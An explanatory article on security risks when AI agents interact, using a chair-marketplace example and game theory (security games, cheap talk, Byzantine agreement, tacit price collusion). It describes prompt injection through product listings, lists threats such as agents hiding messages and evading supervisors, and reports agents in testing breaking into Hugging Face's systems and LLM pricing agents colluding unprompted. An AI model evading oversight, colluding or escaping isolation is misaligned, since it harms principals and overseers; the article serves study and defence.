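# Security risks when autonomous AI agents interact: games, attack surfaces and incidents

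## What changes when AI agents deal with one another?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, usually with software tools. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or someone stops it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Security researchers study these systems because agents that show no problems when tested separately can still form a group that outsiders can exploit or that works against the people it serves.

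Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to buy fifty desk chairs. The agent searches an online marketplace where two furniture dealers each use an agent to set prices and answer questions. The company that owns the marketplace hosts the listings, carries the messages, processes the payments and displays the reviews. Each of the three agents acts for a different principal. The sellers' agents belong to one multi-agent system even if they never exchange a message, because each reads the other's posted price and can react to it.

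In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. They found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare among the companies they consulted in mid-2026. But agents working for different colleagues could run into each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Coding tools already ran worker agents in parallel on parts of a task, and consumers' own agents had begun to use companies' customer services.

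An attack surface consists of all the points where someone can influence a system against its owner's interest. For the buyer's agent, these include every listing, review and web page it reads, its stored notes and its payment tools. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A dishonest dealer might bury such text in a product description. This works because a language model processes the manager's request and the dealer's description as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and other content. Developers can label the boundary, but persistent attackers have consistently found ways around the labels, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others.

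### A game between two sellers

In game theory, the sellers' agents are the players, each agent's options are its strategies, and a payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a player. Suppose each chair costs either dealer $60, and each agent must post a price of $100 or $90 without knowing the other's choice. The buyer's agent gives the whole order to the cheaper seller, or splits it evenly if the prices match. The table gives each dealer's profit.

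| | B asks $100 | B asks $90 |
|---|---|---|
| A asks $100 | A $1,000, B $1,000 | A $0, B $1,500 |
| A asks $90 | A $1,500, B $0 | A $750, B $750 |

If both dealers ask $100 a chair, each sells 25 chairs at a margin of $40 and makes $1,000. But if B asks $100, A can ask $90, sell all 50 chairs at a margin of $30, and make $1,500. If B asks $90, A makes $750 by matching that price and nothing by asking $100. The same is true for B, so both ask $90 and make $750 each, $250 less than if both had asked $100.

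When both sellers charge $90, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A seller that returned to $100 alone would drop from $750 to zero. Both charging $100 is not an equilibrium, because either seller could gain $500 by undercutting the other. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess although both would do better if both stayed silent.

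The office manager is not a player in this game, but she pays $4,500 if both sellers ask $90 and $5,000 if both ask $100, so she is better off while the sellers' agents fail to cooperate. Two agents sending requests to a web service can face payoffs with the same structure. If both flood the service, it slows to a crawl, and everyone would prefer that they cooperate. The payoff table alone therefore doesn't show whether cooperation is good, because that also depends on who else the outcome affects. The table also covers only a single sale. When sellers' agents meet every week, undercutting now can reduce later profits, which changes the calculation.

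### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. It would occur if the office manager needed fifty chairs and two buyer's agents working for her each ordered fifty. Hammond and colleagues deliberately produced miscoordination by training one language model on US driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. These were GPT-3.5 models, so the rates are no guide to current agents. But stronger models could fail in the same way, because two conventions can each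 work well on their own and still conflict.

Conflict, in the broad sense, means that agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. It includes wars and overfishing, but also much smaller problems. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, which would suit its user. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked in advance and then half empty after the cancellations.

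Collusion is cooperation where we wanted competition, such as two sellers' agents that both keep their price at $100. It can arise without developers intending it, since software that learns from its results may learn that high prices raise profits. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems come from agents serving their objectives too well.

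The same report lists seven risk factors behind these failures:

- information asymmetries, where agents hold private information and may deceive or misjudge one another;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters how the whole group behaves;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours agents with bad habits;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
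- commitment and trust, where agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that are all too believable;
- emergent agency, where a collection of harmless parts has goals or abilities that none of the parts has;
- multi-agent security, meaning the new openings that interaction gives to attackers.

In this scheme, security problems are therefore a cause of failure rather than a fourth kind. For example, a single forged message can make two loyal agents miscoordinate.

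### Where the harm starts

In the simplest case, an outsider attacks through one agent and never has to reach the others directly. Someone with no account on the marketplace plants an instruction on a furniture review site, and the buyer's agent reads it and passes the false information or false order on to other agents.

A hostile agent inside the group has more ways to attack than an outsider. A seller's agent, for example, has a valid account and other agents expect messages from it, so it can lie about its stock or about what a rival offered without breaking into anything. The seller may have set it up to cheat, or an attacker may have taken over an honest agent.

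A group of agents can also act against its own principals, even without an attacker. Suppose the office manager adds a second agent to check every purchase before money leaves the account. If both agents run on the same model, the checker may share the buyer's blind spots, or the two may settle into a routine in which the checker approves everything. The manager would then wrongly believe she has an independent check. (Price-fixing by the sellers' agents is different because it benefits the dealers at someone else's expense.) Real cases have been much more serious than lax checking. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation exchanged messages and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

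*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, divides attackers more finely into outsiders, authorised users, members of the group, and whoever controls shared machinery such as the message router or the memory store. In the chair example, the marketplace company controls that machinery, and an intruder there could alter any message or review. All four types are adversaries, so the manager's lazy checker fits none of them. The survey lists that kind of failure only as an outcome, under loss of independence.

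Interaction adds these surfaces to the ones a lone agent already has:

- Messages bring one agent's false statements or hidden instructions into another agent's input, with whatever trust the receiver gives the sender.
- Shared memory and files let text that one agent writes today steer another agent next week, after the writer has gone.
- Shared infrastructure, such as a common server or payment system, lets one agent starve the others of service or gives agents a channel that nobody planned.
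- Identity and reputation become targets, because an attacker who steals an agent's credentials or fakes its reviews gains trust without earning it.
- Delegation passes permissions from one agent to the next, and the limits that the principal set can get lost on the way.

Yang and colleagues would add the step at which a group turns separate opinions into one decision, and the monitoring system itself.

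### A separate field, or old problems at higher speed?

Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that the security of interacting AI agents needs its own field of research. The field would study threats that arise or grow when agents interact, whether they communicate directly or change a shared environment. It would also study defences against these threats and how much those defences reduce performance.

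Part of the argument is that securing each agent does not secure the group. Several agents with limited access can each collect information they are allowed to see, and the combined information can reveal a secret. Another part is that AI agents often communicate in free-form text, while conventional distributed software exchanges messages in fixed formats that a program can check. Free-form text lets agents take on tasks nobody planned for, but it also lets them hide things. A stricter format would prevent some of this hiding and make the agents less useful, and researchers don't yet know how much usefulness would be lost for a given gain in security.

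Schroeder de Witt complains that each discipline has only part of the relevant knowledge, and that none covers ready-trained agents that talk freely and may act strategically. Cryptographers know how to reach agreement when some participants lie, network scientists know how failures cascade, and game theorists know a good deal about incentives. Researchers in AI security have mostly attacked and defended one model at a time. The paper's list of threats, which Schroeder de Witt calls incomplete, shows how broad the proposed field would be.

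| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy breaches and disinformation | Agents leak private information or accept falsehoods, and others pass them on |
| Secret collusion | Agents hide messages inside ordinary-looking text |
| Adversarial stealth | Harmful behaviour escapes detection, sometimes until a trigger sets it off |
| Exploitation | Some agents free-ride on the work of others or monopolise a resource |
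| Swarm attacks | Many agents pool their resources to overwhelm a target |
| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker combines agents with different skills and safeguards |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or undermine the systems that supervise them |
| Multi-agent emergence | Harmful strategies arise from interaction alone, with no intruder |
| Cascade attacks | A local attack spreads into a failure of the whole system |
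| Conflict and social dilemmas | Mixed incentives lead to overuse or escalation at machine speed |
| Societal threats | Agents manipulate large numbers of people with personalised content |

Six national cyber agencies from five countries take the opposite view. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to handle agent security within established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Agents are software that runs on hardware and communicates over networks, and many of their failures already have names. In one of the agencies' scenarios, which is close to the office manager's situation, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes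 contracts and approves payments, which appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal work. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, where a party with few permissions gets one with many to act for it. A standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that every user and program should hold only the permissions its task requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) dates this rule to the 1970s.

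*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this view with eleven real attacks, tracing each to a breach of established principles. In all eleven, information flowed where a sound design would have stopped it. The paper explains even the Hugging Face break-in this way. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a typical agent can use all of its tools whether or not the task needs them, so the established principles have not yet had a fair test.

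But the eleven attacks are thin evidence about groups of agents, though good evidence about single ones, because they hit individual products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. The paper also acknowledges that the old principles fit agents badly in places. A phone app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task may change halfway through. If a second model writes or enforces the rules, that safeguard becomes as unpredictable as the agent it is meant to restrict.

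Yang and colleagues propose removing the interaction in each case and checking whether the failure remains. A poisoned listing can make the buyer's agent overpay with no other agent present, so the group inherits that weakness from the single agent. If the buyer's agent repeats the planted instruction to the manager's other agents, interaction has amplified the harm. Fragments that are harmful only in combination are a third case, because the failure disappears when the agents work separately. The test makes no sense for price-fixing, because collusion is a relation between agents and removing the interaction leaves nothing to measure. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake a failure that occurs in a multi-agent setting for one that depends on interaction.

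By this test, the traditional view is right about the inherited failures and useful for many of the amplified ones, because an agent with few permissions can do little harm with a bad instruction. It fails for the colluding sellers, where Schroeder de Witt has the better argument. Each dealer's agent is allowed to ask $100, so a guard that checks actions one at a time will approve both prices and miss the collusion.

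Reid and colleagues note that much of the management of human organisations carries over to agents: separate duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers. Other practices depend on facts about people that don't hold for agents. A thousand copies of one agent share the same flaw, unlike a thousand employees, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent whose identity lasts only an afternoon. Speed also matters, because a failure can spread through a group of agents before anyone has read the first alert, in which case requiring a human to approve the next step doesn't help.

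## Which games describe agents that may deceive or attack?

The two chair dealers set their prices at the same time, knew each other's profits and exchanged no messages. Attackers seldom work under those conditions. They can study a defence before they act, lie to the agents they deal with, or join a group and tell each member something different. Game theorists and computer scientists had modelled each of these situations before anyone built agents on language models.

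### A defender who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. Economists first used the game to study the advantage a firm gains by moving before its rivals. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few guards or inspections to cover every target, and the follower is an attacker who picks one target. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be covered, but not which ones will be covered on the day. Both players' payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether it was covered.

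Suppose the company that runs the chair marketplace opens two interfaces to outside agents, A for payments and B for reviews. It can inspect traffic on only one at a time. An attacker gains 5 from an uninspected attack on A, 2 from an uninspected attack on B, and nothing from an inspected attack. The company loses whatever the attacker gains.

If the company inspects A with probability p, it leaves A open with probability 1 − p and B open with probability p. On average, an attack on A gains the attacker 5(1 − p) and an attack on B gains 2p. The attacker will choose the attack with the larger gain, so the company does best to make the two equal. Solving 5 − 5p = 2p gives p = 5/7, and either attack then yields an average of 10/7, or about 1.43.

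| Company inspects A | Attack on A pays | Attack on B pays | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With probability 5/7 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| With probability 1/2 | 2.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Never | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the company always inspects A, the attacker goes to B and the company loses 2. The company would lose even more on average by tossing a coin to choose between A and B, so randomizing helps only if it chooses the right probabilities.

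The same balancing works with more targets. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) solves a case with four targets and two guards, in which a caught attacker suffers a loss. The best plan covers the targets with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, so the attacker's expected payoff is zero whichever target they attack. In 2007, Los Angeles airport began using such a model to randomise its road checkpoints, and in 2009 the US air marshals began using one to schedule their flights.

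In the marketplace example, the defender's best plan is the same whether or not the attacker has studied the defence. This is because the game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the best plan for a defender who moves first is also the Nash equilibrium plan when both players choose at the same time. In other games, committing first can change the result. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a player gets 1 if both sides move at the same time, but 2.5 if it first commits publicly to a fifty-fifty mix, because the commitment changes the other side's best response.

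They also proved that the defender's best plan to commit to is always a Nash equilibrium plan too if the attacker hits a single target and a guard who can cover several targets may also cover just some of them. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can therefore use that plan. The proof fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a group of attacking agents could.

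Another problem is that the standard solution (the strong Stackelberg equilibrium) assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender would prefer. At p = 5/7 the attacker is indifferent between A and B. In the zero-sum example this doesn't matter, because the company's expected loss is the same either way. But suppose that a successful attack on B, still worth 2 to the attacker, costs the company 10 because forged reviews drive customers away. An attack on A then costs the company 10/7 on average, while an attack on B costs 50/7, five times as much.

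*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this fragility is normal when the best plan is random. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability 1 the leader's best commitment is either a single fixed action or a random mix that leaves the follower indifferent, so the follower could choose a response that is worse for the leader. The company can protect itself by inspecting A slightly less often, for example 70% of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 from attacking A and 1.4 from attacking B, so it prefers A, and the company's average loss rises only from 1.43 to 1.5. The margin is small, though. If B is really worth 2.2 to the attacker rather than 2, the attacker gains 1.54 on average from attacking B, so it switches to B and the company loses 7 on average.

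### When the leader and follower are language models

To solve a security game, the defender works out the attacker's best response from the attacker's payoffs. An agent built on a language model may not choose that response, because a change in the wording of the text it reads can change what it does.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) models an interaction between a leader, who sends the first message and may be the attacker, and a follower, the agent that reads the message and acts. Each player chooses a prompt, meaning instructions that shape how its language model reasons, instead of choosing a move directly. The language model then turns the prompt and the player's private information into probabilities over messages or actions.

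Zhu defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a reasoning equilibrium, the leader knows the follower's model, information and way of writing prompts, and each player's prompt is the best available given the other's. The resulting messages and actions form the behavioural equilibrium, which an outsider could observe.

A conjectural equilibrium does not require the leader to know all this. Instead, the leader has a family of guesses about how the follower reacts to each message. It picks the best prompt under its current guess, and that guess must be the closest in the family to the follower's actual behaviour. Zhu measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and averages it over the messages the leader sends.

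This is more realistic than assuming that attackers know their targets perfectly, but the leader's closest guess may still be poor if the family contains no good one. The average covers only the messages the leader sends, so the leader can also be badly wrong about messages it never tries and have no reason to find out. Zhu still assumes that each player knows its own payoffs and finds the best prompt for them. Zhu also assumes that each model's response probabilities stay fixed, although developers update models and many agents carry notes from one session to the next.

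In a book chapter later the same year, *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) argued more broadly that full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs are increasingly untenable assumptions in cyber security. The chapter sketches a design that combines many local games between agents into one workflow. Neither work measures how real models play. The first paper's illustration uses assumed numbers, so its framework can so far describe such encounters but not predict them.

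### When do free messages carry information?

In a signalling game, a sender knows something that the receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, then the receiver reads it and acts. Some messages are costly. For example, a chair dealer's agent could post a deposit that it forfeits if the chairs arrive late. This costs a punctual dealer almost nothing and a late one a good deal, so the deposit gives the buyer some evidence that the dealer is punctual. But either dealer could write "we always deliver on time" for free. Economists call such a free message cheap talk if it also binds nobody and the receiver can't check it.

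The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the sender chooses its best message given how the receiver will react, the receiver chooses its best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by the rules of probability. There is always at least one such equilibrium in which messages carry no information, because a sender whose messages are ignored has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver then loses nothing by ignoring them. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that players with identical interests also have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, while in a zero-sum game no cheap talk can help either side.

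Most dealings between agents fall between those extremes. Suppose a worker agent tells a scheduler how many hours of computing time its job needs, and the true need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the worker wants 10 hours more as a cushion. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the gap between the hours granted and the hours it wants. Exact reports can't last, because the worker would add 10 hours if the scheduler believed them, and would add 20 if the scheduler then deducted 10.

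The worker can still report honestly in vaguer terms. Suppose it says "short" if the job needs less than 30 hours and "long" if it needs more, and the scheduler grants the average for each case, 15 or 65 hours. A worker that needs 20 hours would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "short". The boundary is at 30 because a worker that needs exactly 30 hours would like 40, which is equally far from both grants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that under standard assumptions every equilibrium has this form, in which the sender reveals only the interval that contains the truth. The more the sender wants to exaggerate, the coarser the intervals must be. In this example, if the worker wanted 25 or more extra hours, its messages would convey no information.

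*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) also offers two tests for what agents say about their plans. A message is self-committing if the sender would have a reason to do what it said once others believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender would want others to believe it only when it is true. In a single sale, a chair dealer's promise to ask $100 fails both tests, because the dealer would like its rival to believe the promise and would then ask less.

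The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it, the speaker does best by hunting the stag. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that it need not be self-signalling, since a speaker who plans to catch rabbits may also want it believed. In his version, a rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talk would still help a good deal, because people start from the literal meaning of a message and only then ask why the speaker might want them to believe it.

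### A stag hunt with a liar in it

Larger groups need much more trust to cooperate. Suppose that n players each get 4 if all of them hunt the stag, that a player who takes the safe choice gets 2, and that anyone who hunts the stag without full support gets nothing. If each of the others joins independently with probability q, they all join with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so joining is worthwhile only if 4qⁿ⁻¹ > 2. That means q must exceed 50% with two players, about 84% with five and about 93% with ten. A message that raises players' confidence that the others will join can therefore decide the outcome even though it changes no payoff.

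In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Madmoun and Lahlou had four language-model agents play a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each agent could broadcast one word before choosing.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) then tested what happens when one player lies. A Byzantine agent is a participant that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different lies to different peers. Here it was a simple script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Four players played five rounds and saw the history of messages, choices and scores. Each scored 10 if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, stag hunters scored 0, while hare hunters always scored 3. By the calculation above, hunting stag was worthwhile only if a player was about 67% confident that each of the others would do the same. The researchers ran 720 trials with six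 model families, 20 per condition.

Without a liar, the main group of models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) all hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With one liar, the figure had to be zero because hunting the stag requires everyone. How often the other agents kept trying is more informative.

| Share of the other agents hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
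| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One player that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Nearly all the agents believed the first message. After one betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept choosing stag, even though they could not catch it. The agents that switched earned an average of 2.42 points a round, and those that kept choosing stag earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues worry that training a model to be cooperative may make it easy to exploit, although they say they can't separate the effects of training, size and design.

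They describe the two styles as stable across model families, and the data support this for Mixtral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. GPT-4o fits this description less well, because it switched permanently in all 27 trials in four-player groups but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six.

The liar in this game also gained nothing from lying, because hunting hare scores 3 points whatever the others do. The trials therefore measure sabotage rather than profitable deception. The part-time defector scored 2.64 points, when it would have scored 3 by hunting hare every time. El Mir and colleagues read its score as a reward for deceit because it was 11% higher than its victims' 2.37. In Aumann's version, an adversary would have a motive to deceive, because it would gain a point from the victim's trust.

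The study also limited which agents could see each other's words. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one hub agent saw every word and the others saw only the hub's. When the prompt described these limits, all four agents hunted the stag in 5% of rounds in the ring and in none in the star. When the prompt omitted them, all four did so in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star. El Mir and colleagues conclude that awareness of hidden messages destroys cooperation, and that telling agents their network's layout can itself be a weakness.

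The comparison is limited evidence because the prompts differed in more than whether they disclosed the limits. The prompts that disclosed them also told agents to think about what unseen players might have said, and asked them whether cooperating was safe. The other prompts also left out the number of players. Even when every agent could hear everyone, cooperation was 70% with the prompts that disclosed the limits and 100% with the others, so the wording had a large effect. The trials show convincingly that agents can play very differently under the same payoffs depending on how the prompt presents them, but not which part of the prompt was responsible.

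### Agreement when some participants lie

In a stag hunt, one defector is enough to ruin the result, but many systems have to keep working when a few members fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how many failures such a group can tolerate. Its model has no payoffs. Loyal participants follow a fixed procedure, faulty ones may do anything, and a solution is a procedure that works regardless.

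One participant, the coordinator, sends an instruction to the others. The procedure must ensure that all loyal recipients settle on the same instruction and that, if the coordinator is loyal, this is the instruction it sent. Messages arrive reliably and each recipient knows who sent them, but nobody signs them, so a participant can lie about what it heard from someone else.

Three participants can't guarantee that loyal agents will agree with each other and obey a loyal coordinator if one of the three may be faulty. Suppose the coordinator tells agent X to pay an invoice, and agent Y then tells X that the coordinator told Y to refuse. Either Y is lying or the coordinator gave the two agents different instructions, and X can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. X has to pay, because the coordinator may be loyal. But if the coordinator is the liar, Y has to refuse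 for the same reason, and the two loyal agents disagree.

Adding a fourth participant, Z, solves the problem. The coordinator sends its instruction to the three agents, and they tell one another what they received. Each agent then follows the majority of the three reports it has.

| Who is faulty | X's three reports | Y's three reports | Z's three reports | Loyal agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
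| Z, who misreports the coordinator's "pay" | pay, pay, refuse | pay, pay, refuse | (Z is faulty) | pay |
| The coordinator, who tells X and Y to pay and Z to refuse | pay, pay, refuse | pay, pay, refuse | refuse, pay, pay | pay |

If Z lies, X and Y still hold two accurate reports each. If the coordinator lies, all three agents are loyal and share the same set of reports, so they reach the same majority. A group of n participants can tolerate f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1, so two liars require seven participants. Three participants cannot withstand one liar, and this limit extends to larger groups because each of the three could simulate a third of the larger group. If six participants could withstand two liars, three could then withstand one. The procedure also needs at least f + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case.

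Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because Y can no longer misreport the coordinator's instruction without X noticing. However, a signature proves who sent a message, not that its content is true.

By the theorem, a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not find it by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) describes groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, built on two small Qwen3 models, that had to agree on a number when no agent had a reason to prefer any particular one. Larger groups agreed more slowly and less often even when every agent was honest, and mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt made agreement rarer. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse.

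*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise reports that prompted agents failed to agree even in groups well inside the safe range of 3f + 1. Larger models might do better, but designers can instead have ordinary software carry out the procedure and leave only the opinions to the models. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) takes a step in that direction by adapting a classical method in which each participant discards extreme values from its neighbours before combining the rest. Each receiver also judges how much confidence a message deserves, whereas an earlier method used the confidence that senders claimed, which a dishonest sender could exaggerate.

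### Unknown payoffs and shared faults

All these models need inputs that are hard to get. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that a game in which both sides know all the payoffs is at best an approximation. Airport police can list and rank their terminals, but the possible targets in a system of AI agents are far more open-ended, and an attacker's interest in each is mostly a guess. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games for deciding which human feedback to audit before a model learns from it. To fill in the payoffs, an auditor would have to estimate how much each corrupted item would change the finished model's behaviour, even though the people supplying the feedback might be working together. The paper lists this as an open problem.

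Language models may not play an equilibrium even when the payoffs are known. El Mir and colleagues gave their agents the full payoff rule and told them to care only about their own score. After four rounds with an agent that always lied, the other agents still chose the stag 38% of the time in the fifth round. Human players also depart from theory. Designers of anti-poaching patrols therefore replace the perfectly rational attacker with a statistical model, fitted to data, in which attackers are more likely to choose attractive and poorly guarded targets but don't always choose the best one. The same could be done for AI agents, but a fit for one language model and prompt may not work for another.

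The Byzantine bound has a different weakness, which is that someone must fix the maximum number of faulty participants in advance, although those participants may conspire in any way. If seven agents each fail independently on 5% of inputs, three or more fail together on about 0.4% of inputs, so planning for two faults looks prudent. If the seven are copies of one model that always fail on the same inputs, they exceed the two-fault limit on 5% of inputs, about thirteen times as often, and adding more copies doesn't help. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. A hostile text that fools one copy may well fool the rest, raising the number of faults from zero to seven at once. Copies that make the same honest mistake will also agree on a wrong answer, which no agreement procedure can detect.

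Supporters of these models reply that they are benchmarks and needn't predict behaviour. Kim and colleagues accept that attackers will rarely see a whole auditing plan, but assume they can as a conservative design principle, because a plan that works despite a partial leak should also work in milder conditions. The marketplace example supports this view. Inspecting A with probability 5/7 holds the average loss to 10/7 whether the attacker calculates, guesses or follows a badly written prompt, because both attacks cause the same average loss. This guarantee requires correct payoffs and a zero-sum game, but not a rational attacker. In the version where the company loses 10 from an attack on B, the guarantee no longer holds and the defender has to consider how the attacker chooses.

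Theoretical benchmarks are most useful for ruling things out. A buyer's agent should give no weight to a free message that the seller would want it to believe whether true or false. If messages are unsigned, neither prompting nor a better model can make a group of three safe when one member may lie arbitrarily. But the theory can't be used to work out how many faults to plan for. For a group of copies of the same model, that requires measuring how often the copies fail together.

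## When do agents collude without being told to?

The two chair dealers faced a single sale. If their agents compete for an order every week, each can respond to the other's last price, and keeping the price high can earn more than undercutting. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by responding to each other's prices, without an agreement. In several experiments, agents instructed to maximise long-run profit colluded this way without being told to.

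### Why repeated sales can support high prices

Suppose two sellers offer the same good and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. At the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, they earn 10 a round, split equally. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, charging the monopoly price until someone undercuts and only their cost in every round after that. A seller that undercuts by a penny earns about 10 that round and nothing afterwards.

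Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a seller values the next round's profit relative to this round's. To a seller that keeps colluding, present and future profits are worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ). Collusion holds if this is at least the 10 that undercutting earns, so δ must be at least 1/2. With n sellers, each gets only 10/n a round from colluding, but undercutting still earns 10. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

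For the chair dealers, undercutting gains $500 in the first week and costs $250 in every later week, because both then earn $750 instead of $1,000. If the rival always notices a price cut, they can keep the price at $100 as long as δ is at least 500/(500 + 250), or 2/3. If the rival notices only half the time, the expected punishment is half as large and δ must be at least 500/(500 + 125), or 0.8. If the rival never notices, undercutting is more profitable however patient the seller is.

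Most businesses would pass the patience test easily. A seller that discounts profits by 5% a year and changes its prices daily has a daily discount factor of about 0.9999. The obstacles to collusion are more likely to be noticing price cuts and settling on a common price.

Settling on a price is hard because many outcomes can last. According to the folk theorem, an infinitely repeated game with patient enough players has an equilibrium for almost any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the worst its rivals could force on it. The two sellers could share a profit of 6 instead of 10, and the condition would still be δ ≥ 1/2. They could split the 10 unevenly, 7 to 3, if the seller with the smaller share had a discount factor of at least 0.7. Pricing at cost in every round is also an equilibrium. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues point out in *How language model agents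 reshape price competition* (2026) that the theory shows which outcomes can persist, but not which one a particular set of agents will reach.

The argument also requires that the sellers not know which round is the last. If they both know, neither has a reason to collude in that round. The threat of later punishment then can't sustain collusion in the round before, and the same reasoning rules it out in every earlier round.

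### From trial-and-error software to language models

In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that two simple learning programs could settle by themselves on prices above the competitive level, without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which means that each kept a running estimate of how well every price paid off after each combination of last round's prices. Each usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. They also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, a pattern that Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls the signature of tacit collusion.

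Q-learning is slow. Calvano and colleagues counted a program as having finished learning only when its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about business and competition, and they need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They showed each agent recent results and its own notes, and told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention coordination. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. How far they rose depended on seemingly innocuous wording in the prompt, and the agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes.

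Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it involves older software. Assad and colleagues found that in German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Sellers with different patience, data and numbers

Calvano and Fish mostly studied sellers that ran the same software with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* whether collusion survives when sellers differ. Their theoretical model generalises the chair calculation. If G is the one-off gain from undercutting, L is the loss in each later round and ρ is the probability that the rival detects the cut, a seller keeps colluding only if its patience δ is at least G/(G + ρL). Every seller has to meet this condition, so one impatient seller can end the collusion. A seller whose rival can't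 see its prices needs more patience to resist undercutting.

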